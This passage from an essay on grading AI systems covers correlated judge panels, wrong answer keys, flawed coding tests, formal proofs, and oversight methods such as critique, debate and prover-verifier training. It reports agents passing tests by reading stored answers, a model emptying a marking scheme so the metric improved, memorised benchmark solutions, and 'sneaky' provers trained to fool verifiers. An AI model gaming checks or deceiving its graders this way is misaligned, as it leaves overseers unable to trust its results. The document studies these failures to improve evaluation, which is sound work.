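Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a mixed panel adds. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as ground truth. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

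9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

An unlimited number of graders with this correlation would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets and compared the panel's accuracy with what a simulation predicted for independent graders.

| Task | Independent votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single grader | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
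| Sentence relations, mixed texts | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence relations, image captions | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Agreement within the panel was also weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it appeared. On the first task, unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas the rate would have been about 0.02% if the graders had been independent. Asking the graders to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

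Models from different companies were sometimes very similar. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best grader from each family, the seven that remained were worth 1.93 votes, slightly fewer than the full panel.

Ambiguous questions explain part of this, but even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. That comparison is biased in people's favor, because the same pool of annotators supplied the ground truth, so a mistake that most of them made could not count as an error.

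A panel is still somewhat useful to an evaluator who doesn't know which grader is best, since finding out requires ground truth. On the first task, the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than its average member, which was right about 67.5% of the time. Chen's results suggest that panels work best when their members are about equally good. On hard questions, a majority vote of three models of mixed quality was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three. Combining three models of similar quality was 2.7 points more accurate than combining three attempts by the best single model. Chen's models were answering questions rather than grading, but the same statistical reasoning applies to votes on whether an answer is correct.

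Giving less weight to graders with similar errors has added little accuracy so far. Kuai and colleagues combined three graders on a test of 500 questions. A simple majority vote was 84.7% accurate, weighting graders by accuracy alone gave 88.1%, and weighting them by both accuracy and shared errors gave 88.2%. The difference between the two weighted results is negligible on a test of that size.

### Reporting similarity and adding evidence

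Goel and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how similar the grader is to each model and correct for it. A similarity figure next to the score would at least let readers see when a grader is likely to favour one model. The figure needs a margin of error, because Klein and colleagues found that estimates of error consistency have an uncertainty range about 0.2 wide even with 400 questions. Evaluators also can't tell from the figure how many points to subtract from the score. To work that out, they need expert labels for each pair of grader and model, and using a grader weaker than the model can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

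Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to detect some of the errors two graders share without knowing the correct answers. Each grader judges a claim and its opposite on separate occasions, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both graders accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. After the researchers corrected for models' tendency to answer yes, the check detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' ordinary verdicts. It can't detect the rest because both graders consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

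Giving a grader better evidence can help more than adding another grader. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three model graders to check claims with and without the source text the claims were supposed to reflect. The source raised the graders' balanced accuracy from 56.5–58.7% to 77.5–79.5%. The most expensive grader, which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, did far worse without the source than the weakest grader did with it. A source text lets a grader check a claim without relying on its training, where it may have picked up the same mistake as the model. This only works if a reliable source exists and contains the relevant facts.

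## Answer keys, tests and formal proofs as ground truth

Most of the graders that missed convincing errors in these experiments read an answer and judged whether it seemed right. The strongest reply to the argument is that evaluators can often avoid grading that way. A program that compares a number with a stored answer, runs code or checks a formal proof gives the same verdict however fluent the answer is. Premise 1 is false for such a grader, so it doesn't matter whether the remaining errors look more convincing.

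### When checking is easier than solving

Checking an answer often takes much less skill than finding it, so a weak grader can sometimes reliably grade a far stronger model's answers. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), calls this difference the asymmetry of verification. Someone solving a sudoku may have to try many candidates, but a checker only has to confirm that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9.

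Wei also describes tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following another person's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet would take years, although anyone can propose one in a sentence.

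A layperson can see that a website's photos load, but not whether an attacker could steal its users' passwords. This complicates one of Wei's examples of easy checking, that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A site is secure only if everything an attacker might try fails. Even a small program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second.

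Evaluators can make checking easier by preparing answer keys or tests in advance. With an answer key, marking a competition problem is trivial, and with good tests, nobody has to read the code line by line. Kim's *Rethinking verifiability* separates problems that contain their own check from problems that need extra information, such as stored answers. The difference matters because a stored answer can be wrong.

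Wei argues that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check, since developers can check a model's answers and train it on the results. He also observes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years are quick to mark and have agreed answers, and that other benchmarks would struggle to become popular. If so, most published scores come from the tasks where grading works best, and are weak evidence of how well anyone can grade other tasks.

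### When the key is wrong

Suppose a model answers 98% of questions correctly and the answer key is correct on 96% of the same questions. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that they never give the same wrong answer. Out of 10,000 questions, the model matches the key on 9,408 and is marked wrong on the other 592. In 392 of those 592 cases, or 66%, the model is right and the key is wrong.

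| Model's true accuracy | Reported score | Answers marked wrong, per 10,000 | Of these, answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.6% | 4,240 | 240 (6%) |
| 90% | 86.4% | 1,360 | 360 (26%) |
| 98% | 94.1% | 592 | 392 (66%) |
| 99.5% | 95.5% | 448 | 398 (89%) |

The answer key has the same error rate in every row, but its errors account for a larger share of the failures as the model makes fewer mistakes.

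The key is still a good grader for ranking models. Its acceptance rate is 96% and its detection rate is 100%, so each point of real improvement adds 0.96 points to the score, compared with 0.12 for the lenient grader of models B and C in the earlier example. The key's scores are somewhat too low, but the order of the models is right and doesn't depend on how persuasive they are.

If 4% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 96%. A model that reliably scores higher must be reproducing some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because its training data contained the benchmark or the same mistaken sources.

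### Audits of expert-level questions

Real answer keys can be well below 96% accurate, especially for very hard questions, because whoever writes the key has to solve the problem first. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review all of them, with help from models. They confirmed 668 questions without changes and revised 1,143. The other 689 remained uncertain, because settling them required outside references, unstated assumptions or expertise the reviewers lacked, or because experts disagreed.

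One faulty question concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often the larger model would accept the drafted words if the two models were identical. The answer key gave less than 100%, because hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two roles. In theory the answer is exactly 100%, since identical models assign the same probabilities.

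On the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues had revised, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 19% to 49%. On the whole benchmark, GPT-5.2's rose from 33% to 43% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 40% to 48%. As expected from the invented example, the ranking of the seven models with published results stayed the same, except that the revision broke a tie. Wrong keys had also made the models look more overconfident than they were. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the revised questions fell from 63 to 28 points, because many of the confident answers that had been marked wrong were correct.

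Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation or the formatting, so they corrected fewer than 1,143 wrong answers. The reviewers used models' attempts at the questions to find suspicious ones and suggest repairs. This could have biased the revised key towards answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems with answers a program can mark, had similar trouble. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the original problems, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

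Models sometimes exposed the faults by answering correctly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that the marking program was wrong on a problem that GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 had answered correctly. Epoch AI could mark the old answers again and adjust the scores. This is a major advantage of an answer key over a reader's judgement, because one correction fixes every model's score.

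A program can't always tell whether an answer matches the key, so many evaluators use a model as the grader. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 4,428 olympiad problems. A mathematician reviewed every problem twice, and the team edited 647. They set aside another 247 as unsuitable for marking against a stored answer, many because they asked for a proof or lacked a figure. In one case, GPT-5's reply was a request for the problem's missing figure, and the grader marked it wrong.

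The team then had two model graders, Omni-Judge and the more capable GPT-5 mini, compare answers with the cleaned key. Mathematicians examined 100 cases where the graders disagreed about GPT-5's answers. The benchmark was still at fault in 14 of them. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. In one case, the key gave a sum of *n* terms and GPT-5 gave a short formula with the same value. The graders' scores differed most on the hardest problems, by 12 points for one of the five models tested, and the choice of grader changed which model came first.

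The better grader can also do worse when the key is wrong. One problem was to find all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key listed four pairs, but GPT-5 gave a general condition that also covers others, such as 9 and 2, where 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini rejected this correct answer because it had been instructed to treat the key as correct, while Omni-Judge accepted it.

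Strong models make such faults easier to find. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study of statistical reasoning that shares its title with the earlier work on image recognition, rechecked every multiple-choice question on which at most one model agreed with the key, and found two wrong answers in the key to a 28-question school exam. The method can't find errors that the models share with the key, because those questions aren't rechecked.

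A program can also compute the answers. *VeRA* (2026) creates new versions of competition problems this way, and an expert audit of 220 of them found no errors. That result is consistent with a true error rate of up to 1.4%, or 2.0% if versions that share an answer program are counted once, since a faulty program would affect every version that uses it. When the same method made problems harder, only 1,733 of 2,299 candidates passed the first audit, and another 454 passed after repairs.

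### Tests that fail good code and pass bad code

In programming, tests usually replace an answer key because many different programs can be correct. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks taken from problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code, and its change to the code passes if it makes certain failing tests succeed without breaking others. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers vetted the tasks, with three people reviewing each. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

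*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test imported a function named "get_annotation", which was not in the task description, so a correct fix with any other function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. One description included only a single repair to a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that made three repairs.

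GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the task description did not mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the option from the release notes of Django, the project in question. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of tasks or official solutions from memory. A model trained on the answer can therefore pass a faulty test that a competent programmer would fail, so a higher score can reflect exposure to the benchmark.

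OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the leading models' score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a score of 80.3% must include at least 10 percentage points from broken tasks.

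Some of the broken tasks had tests that covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while reviewers working with AI agents did so in 4.1%. Such tests lower the detection rate, as a lenient reader does. They are also a poor training target, as the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues showed.

### Code that passes but that nobody would accept

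Tests can also measure something accurately and still miss what the user wants. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a project) to review 296 AI-written changes. Nearly all of them had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the model-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. They approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' benchmark scores were on average 24 percentage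 points higher than their approval rates.

Some rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A person who only wants the program to run may not care about verbosity or conventions, so the rejection rate overstates how often the tests missed an outright error. The models also had only one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments.

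The results give only weak support to the idea that tests become less reliable as models improve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing code did not do what it was supposed to. The next two Claude models in the study mostly improved in other ways, including code quality. Across all five models, the gap between test scores and maintainers' approval grew by 9.6 points a year, but METR's estimate was uncertain. Among models that were the best available at release, the growth was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

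Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to test whether maintainers would accept a model's code changes. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, setting out what they would require before accepting a change. A solution that fails any requirement scores zero. For one requirement, the grading program runs the model's tests for its own fix on the original, broken code. The tests must fail there, because a test that passes on broken code can't detect the fault.

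Another task requires a program to print all its warnings through a single function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The screen output is the same either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there, which the maintainer's requirements rule out.

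Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more such requirements. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the bug report mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 came first at launch with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The stricter criteria separated models that had seemed fairly close.

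Even code that maintainers have accepted isn't reliable ground truth. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, partly because reviewers found subtle flaws in the adopted code. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in the adopted code, and Cognition reported it to the project.

FrontierCode still relies partly on judgement. A language model scores some aspects of code quality, and another adapts the tests to fit solutions with different function names. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer misclassifications than SWE-Bench Pro, though elsewhere in the same post they apply the 81% only to wrong solutions that pass. The tasks are private, which protects them from leaking into training data but makes the grading hard for outsiders to inspect. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the earlier version "Not enough info".

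### Graders that run checks

A model grader can also gather evidence before it decides. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes graders that run code, open files, query databases or look up sources. This helps most when the grader is assessing an agent's work. If an agent reports that it has updated a customer's record, the grader can't tell from the report alone whether the update happened, but it can open the record and check.

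In a comparison of five such graders on three benchmarks, You et al. found no consistent improvement over ordinary graders. But those benchmarks mainly test agreement with people's preferences, and the survey calls for tests of whether graders find the right evidence. Writing the checks is also hard. In *VerifierBench*, programs that models wrote to check agents' work rejected many valid solutions.

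*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), an engineer's account, describes a system in which one model rated code from 1 to 5 and a second model rewrote the rating instructions to bring the ratings closer to human ones. The second model once replaced the entire marking scheme with a placeholder. The grader's replies then contained no ratings, so the program filled in a 3 every time. Because 3 was close to the human average, the typical error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty scheme.

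In another case, agents passed every test by reading stored answers, although their true success rate was 68%. Wahi now lets mechanical checks overrule the model grader but never the reverse, and adds tests that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating. These measures depend on correct reference answers, and a mislabelled example once led the system to delete correct rules.

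### What a formal proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check it. Someone writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean, and then a person or a model writes the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The proof must not leave gaps or add its own axioms, and Lean can report if it does either. Unlike a set of tests, a proof can cover infinitely many cases.

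The kernel is kept small so that people can trust it. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of notes on proof checking, makes the general point that people can trust a weak system more because it handles only small steps. The kernel needs no mathematical insight, so it can check a proof that no human could have found. It would reject the faulty step in ChatGPT's First Proof attempt, which treated "almost every" starting state as "every" one.

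Lean guarantees that the formal statement is true given the axioms, but not that the statement means what its author intended. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. Formally, for every number *N* there is a prime *p* greater than *N* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If the author forgets the words "greater than *N*", the primes 3 and 5 prove the statement for every *N*, and Lean's kernel accepts the proof because every step is correct.

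This matters most when there are many statements to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. If a model writes the statement as well as the proof, a person has to judge whether the statement is the right one, so premise 1 applies again. Checking the statement is still much less work than checking the proof, because the statement is usually far shorter.

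An evaluator can avoid part of this difficulty by choosing the problems first. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and asked models to prove or disprove them in Lean. Because Lean checks the proofs, the benchmark needs no answer key and can include questions that no human has answered. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four systems scored zero.

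Formal proofs can also apply to software, where the statement being proved sets out what the program must or must not do. How much the proof covers depends on the statement's exact wording.

A formal proof can show that a program cannot crash on any input up to a set size, even when there are far too many such inputs to test one by one. But the proof does not cover larger inputs, and a program that never crashes can still compute the wrong result. Someone who hears only that the program is "verified" may assume the proof shows much more than it does.

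All these methods move the risk of an unnoticed error from the model's answer to the standard it is checked against, which may be a stored answer, a list of tests or a formal theorem. People choose that standard, and their choices differ. Alperen Keles, for example, doubts that two people would ever come up with exactly the same tests for one software system. Evaluators can at least examine the standard before any model answers, and a fixed standard doesn't get worse as models improve. But harder tasks need standards that are harder to get right, and the audits show how often experts get those wrong.

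### Tasks without such a check

No answer key, test or formal statement can settle whether an essay argues well, whether advice suits a particular patient, or whether a research plan is worth a year of someone's time. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* argues that such tasks have too little in common to form a single category. Some have a definite answer that is expensive to obtain, like the effect of a diet. A forecast may be checkable just by waiting, but the model may be obsolete by the time the outcome is known. People may disagree about what makes an essay or a policy proposal good, which leaves no fixed standard to check it against.

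Evaluators can still check parts of these answers. In a report on whether to buy a company, a program can redo the arithmetic and a grader with web access can confirm the quotations. The report could pass all these checks and still omit a lawsuit that makes the purchase a bad idea, and only a grader who knew to look for lawsuits would notice.

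## Human experts and the tools that help them check

When no program can determine whether an answer is right, an expert has to read it. AI has made papers, proofs and business plans much quicker to produce, but checking them has not sped up as much.

### More work than experts can read

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the last two years. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665. The programme committee has 99 members, so even if only one member read each paper, each would have about 17 to read. Submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR grew faster, from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*.

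STOC's organisers write that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. An author who doesn't understand a proof can't check it, so the referee may be the first person to check it. In its call for papers, STOC therefore requires a 20 to 30 minute video of an author explaining the work, and limits each author to five papers. The video shows whether the author understands the proof, which is only indirect evidence that the proof is correct. Watching all 1,665 videos would take at least 555 hours, though reviewers don't have to watch them. ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, or to one if the author has never published at a major conference in the field.

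The problem extends beyond conferences. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Respondents also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output. Untested hypotheses are different from unchecked answers, but both pile up when they become easier to produce without becoming easier to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

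*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, which the messages would not show.

### What experts can do with enough time

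In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business experts write 413 tasks based on cases they had worked on, such as a decision about staff that has to go through a German works council. The experts then graded answers from six leading models without knowing which model had written which. Two experts graded each answer with a checklist, gave it general scores for qualities such as reasoning, and ranked the six answers to each task. Grading a task took each expert about five hours, or 50 minutes per answer, for a total of more than 4,000 hours across all experts.

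Even with that much time, two experts often disagreed about the same answers. The rank correlation between their direct rankings was 0.34, which means that, ignoring ties, they put about two thirds of the pairs in the same order. For rankings derived from the checklist, the correlation was 0.43. The averages were much steadier, and the ten strictest experts ranked the models in almost the same order as the ten most lenient. Experts can therefore compare models fairly reliably over hundreds of tasks even if they are unsure about many single answers. But the tasks have no ground truth apart from expert opinion, so an error that most of the experts overlooked would not average out.

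A model grader, DeepSeek V4-Pro, agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.51. Arnal and colleagues consider this misleading because the grader exaggerated the differences between models. On a scale from 1 to 5, its average for Claude Fable 5 was 4.54, compared with the experts' 4.14, and its average for the weakest model was 2.72, compared with their 3.04. But on the checklist, it was slightly stricter than the experts with the best model and much stricter with the worst, so it didn't overrate strong models in general.

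Experts can also be tested on answers with known flaws. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains correct and flawed solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on logic. Experts marked the errors. Models then had to decide whether each solution or sentence was flawed and, if so, say what was wrong. Other experts did the same for some of the datasets.

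| Material | Flaws that experts named correctly | Flaws that the best model named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 34% | 80% |
| Sentences about surgery | 85% | 82% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Sentences about American law | 59% | 82% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 60% | 77% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | 26% | 40% |

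The first row comes from one clinician, and the surgery figure comes from a majority vote of three. The medical questions were also chosen to be difficult for models. On the simpler task of separating correct from flawed medical answers, the clinician had an F1 score of 0.55. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted, and a perfect score is 1. Someone who accepted every answer unread would have scored 0.44, and the best model scored 0.94.

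These figures probably understate what people can do. Several clinicians set the ground truth for the medical answers, so a single clinician who disagreed with them counted as wrong. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions of an error matched, which may have favoured the way models describe errors. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who grades reasoning, because both people and models tended to miss the flaws in an argument that reached the right verdict. A grader can also detect that a solution is wrong without knowing why. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at separating correct from flawed science solutions, but worse at naming the flaw. Rejecting a flawed answer for the wrong reason still counts as a detection, but a grader who does this may do much worse on the next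 set of answers.

### Critique

If models find flaws that experts miss, experts could use them as assistants. This is a form of "scalable oversight", the usual name for methods meant to let people supervise systems that are better than they are at the task. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried the simplest version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People who answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model alone or people without help.

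Critique limits the assistant to listing possible flaws in an answer. The expert checks each one before deciding whether to accept the answer. The method assumes that a flaw is easier to recognise once the assistant has pointed it out, and that mistaken criticism is easy to dismiss. For instance, a non-specialist might not notice the "almost every" slip in the First Proof example, but could compare the proof with the theorem it cites once told where to look.

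In an early experiment in 2022, William Saunders and colleagues showed people model-written critiques of summaries. An earlier version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws, though the tasks were simple compared with ones that need deep expertise. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring errors. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but teams of people and models did so less often than the model alone.

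False alarms matter more as the answers improve. Suppose a critic flags 80% of flawed answers and 20% of sound ones.

| | 5 flawed answers in 100 | 1 flawed answer in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers flagged | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Sound answers flagged | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 4% |

In both cases the expert reviews only 21 to 23 answers instead of 100. But when only one flag in 26 is right, an expert may start dismissing flags, much as radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. The expert also never sees the flawed answers that the critic failed to flag. If the critic tends to miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answers, the unflagged answers will contain the errors that most need a second opinion.

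*FindTheFlaws* also gives some idea of how much critics still miss. On graduate-level science questions, the best model named the actual flaw in 69% of flawed solutions. When o3 was given both the correct and the flawed solution, it identified the same first error as the solution's author 79% of the time. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the difference suggests that critics can find some flaws only if they know the right answer.

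Conferences already use automated critique. In 2026, STOC offered authors a one-time automated review of their papers, and it now also lets reviewers use models.

### Debate

A single critic can make mistakes that nobody challenges, so debate adds an opponent. In the usual set-up, two copies of a strong model defend different answers to the same question, arguing and replying in turn, typically for three rounds. A weaker judge, either a person or a model, then reads the transcript and picks a winner. Training rewards a debater for winning, whether or not its answer is true.

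Debate could still favour the truth if false claims are reliably harder to defend than to refute. A debater with a false answer has to make every step of the argument look sound, while the opponent only has to find one flawed step. The judge can then settle that step and ignore most of the argument. If honest debaters win more often as a result, training models to win should make them more honest.

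Recchia and colleagues describe a case where debate could fail. Suppose two models debate which word is most likely to come next in a document. A strong model may be good at predicting the word but unable to explain the thousands of patterns it relies on. If another word is easier to justify, a debater has a better chance of winning by defending that one. The same could happen wherever people or models can judge better than they can explain, as when an experienced doctor senses that a patient is ill before being able to say why. Another risk is a long argument whose error is spread so thinly across its steps that the honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't point to the faulty step.

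Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on QuALITY, the set of questions about long passages that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the passage but the judges couldn't. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. In Wen's experiment, training for persuasion made judges less accurate, but nobody there argued for the other side.

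In these debates, the judges also gained access to quotations from a passage they couldn't otherwise see. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues separated this benefit from the effect of the arguments by adding mathematics, programming and logic questions. Model judges did better with debate than when they heard from one model that had been told to argue for a right or wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and results on the other tasks were mixed. Those mixed results are more relevant to an expert grading a proof, who already has the whole proof.

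### Provers and verifiers

Critique and debate help a judge check an answer after a model has written it, whereas prover-verifier training is meant to make the model write answers that are easier to check. The ideal comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover has to convince a much weaker verifier. In a perfect system, the prover could convince the verifier of every true answer and no false one, so the acceptance rate and the detection rate would both be 100%.

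In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained language models on school mathematics problems. They trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it rated highly. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but that prover solved somewhat fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct.

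The same people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Training against a checker can therefore make answers clearer or more deceptive, depending on what is rewarded. The method needs problems with known answers, since otherwise the developer can't tell which prover to reward. It also assumes that explanations of false answers can't resemble explanations of true ones closely enough to fool the verifier, which is more plausible for school mathematics than for business advice.

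In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) borrowed the idea without training any models. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five claims that can be checked separately. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover has to defend that claim or change its answer. The exchange can last up to 12 turns. An answer counts as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

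They used Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The acceptance and detection rates below follow from their results.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Prover's accuracy | Acceptance rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 84% | 48% |
| Same pair, at least one challenge required | GPQA Diamond | 80% | 73% | 68% |
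| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 78% | 54% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 20% | 23% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 40% | 69% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 46% | 67% | 61% |

On GPQA Diamond, all three verifiers are smaller models than their provers, yet they can partly separate right answers from wrong ones. Requiring a challenge raised the share of wrong answers Haiku caught from 48% to 68%, but it also made Haiku reject more correct ones. GPT-5.4-mini was very strict. In chemistry, it accepted only 15 of 93 answers, but all 15 were right. Since about 61% of GPT-5.4's chemistry answers were right, 15 answers picked at random would all be right less than once in a thousand attempts. A small model can therefore find real faults in a stronger model's argument, perhaps because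 even someone who doesn't know the answer can notice a step that doesn't follow from the previous one.

Another method is to ask the prover the same question eight times and trust the answer only when all eight match. With Sonnet 4.6, this selected 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. The verifier that had to make at least one challenge selected 65%, with 89.9% right, which is slightly worse, but it used about six model calls instead of eight. The two methods make different mistakes. On 12 questions, all eight answers agreed but were wrong, and the verifier withheld approval on eight of those questions. It also withheld approval from 27 answers that were consistent and right. Where both methods approved, 96.3% of the answers were correct.

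### When the judge falls further behind

Interactive proofs become very reliable in theory because an error has to go undetected through many rounds. As with panels of graders, extra rounds help only if the failures are independent, and a verifier that lacks the relevant knowledge can fail the same way every time.

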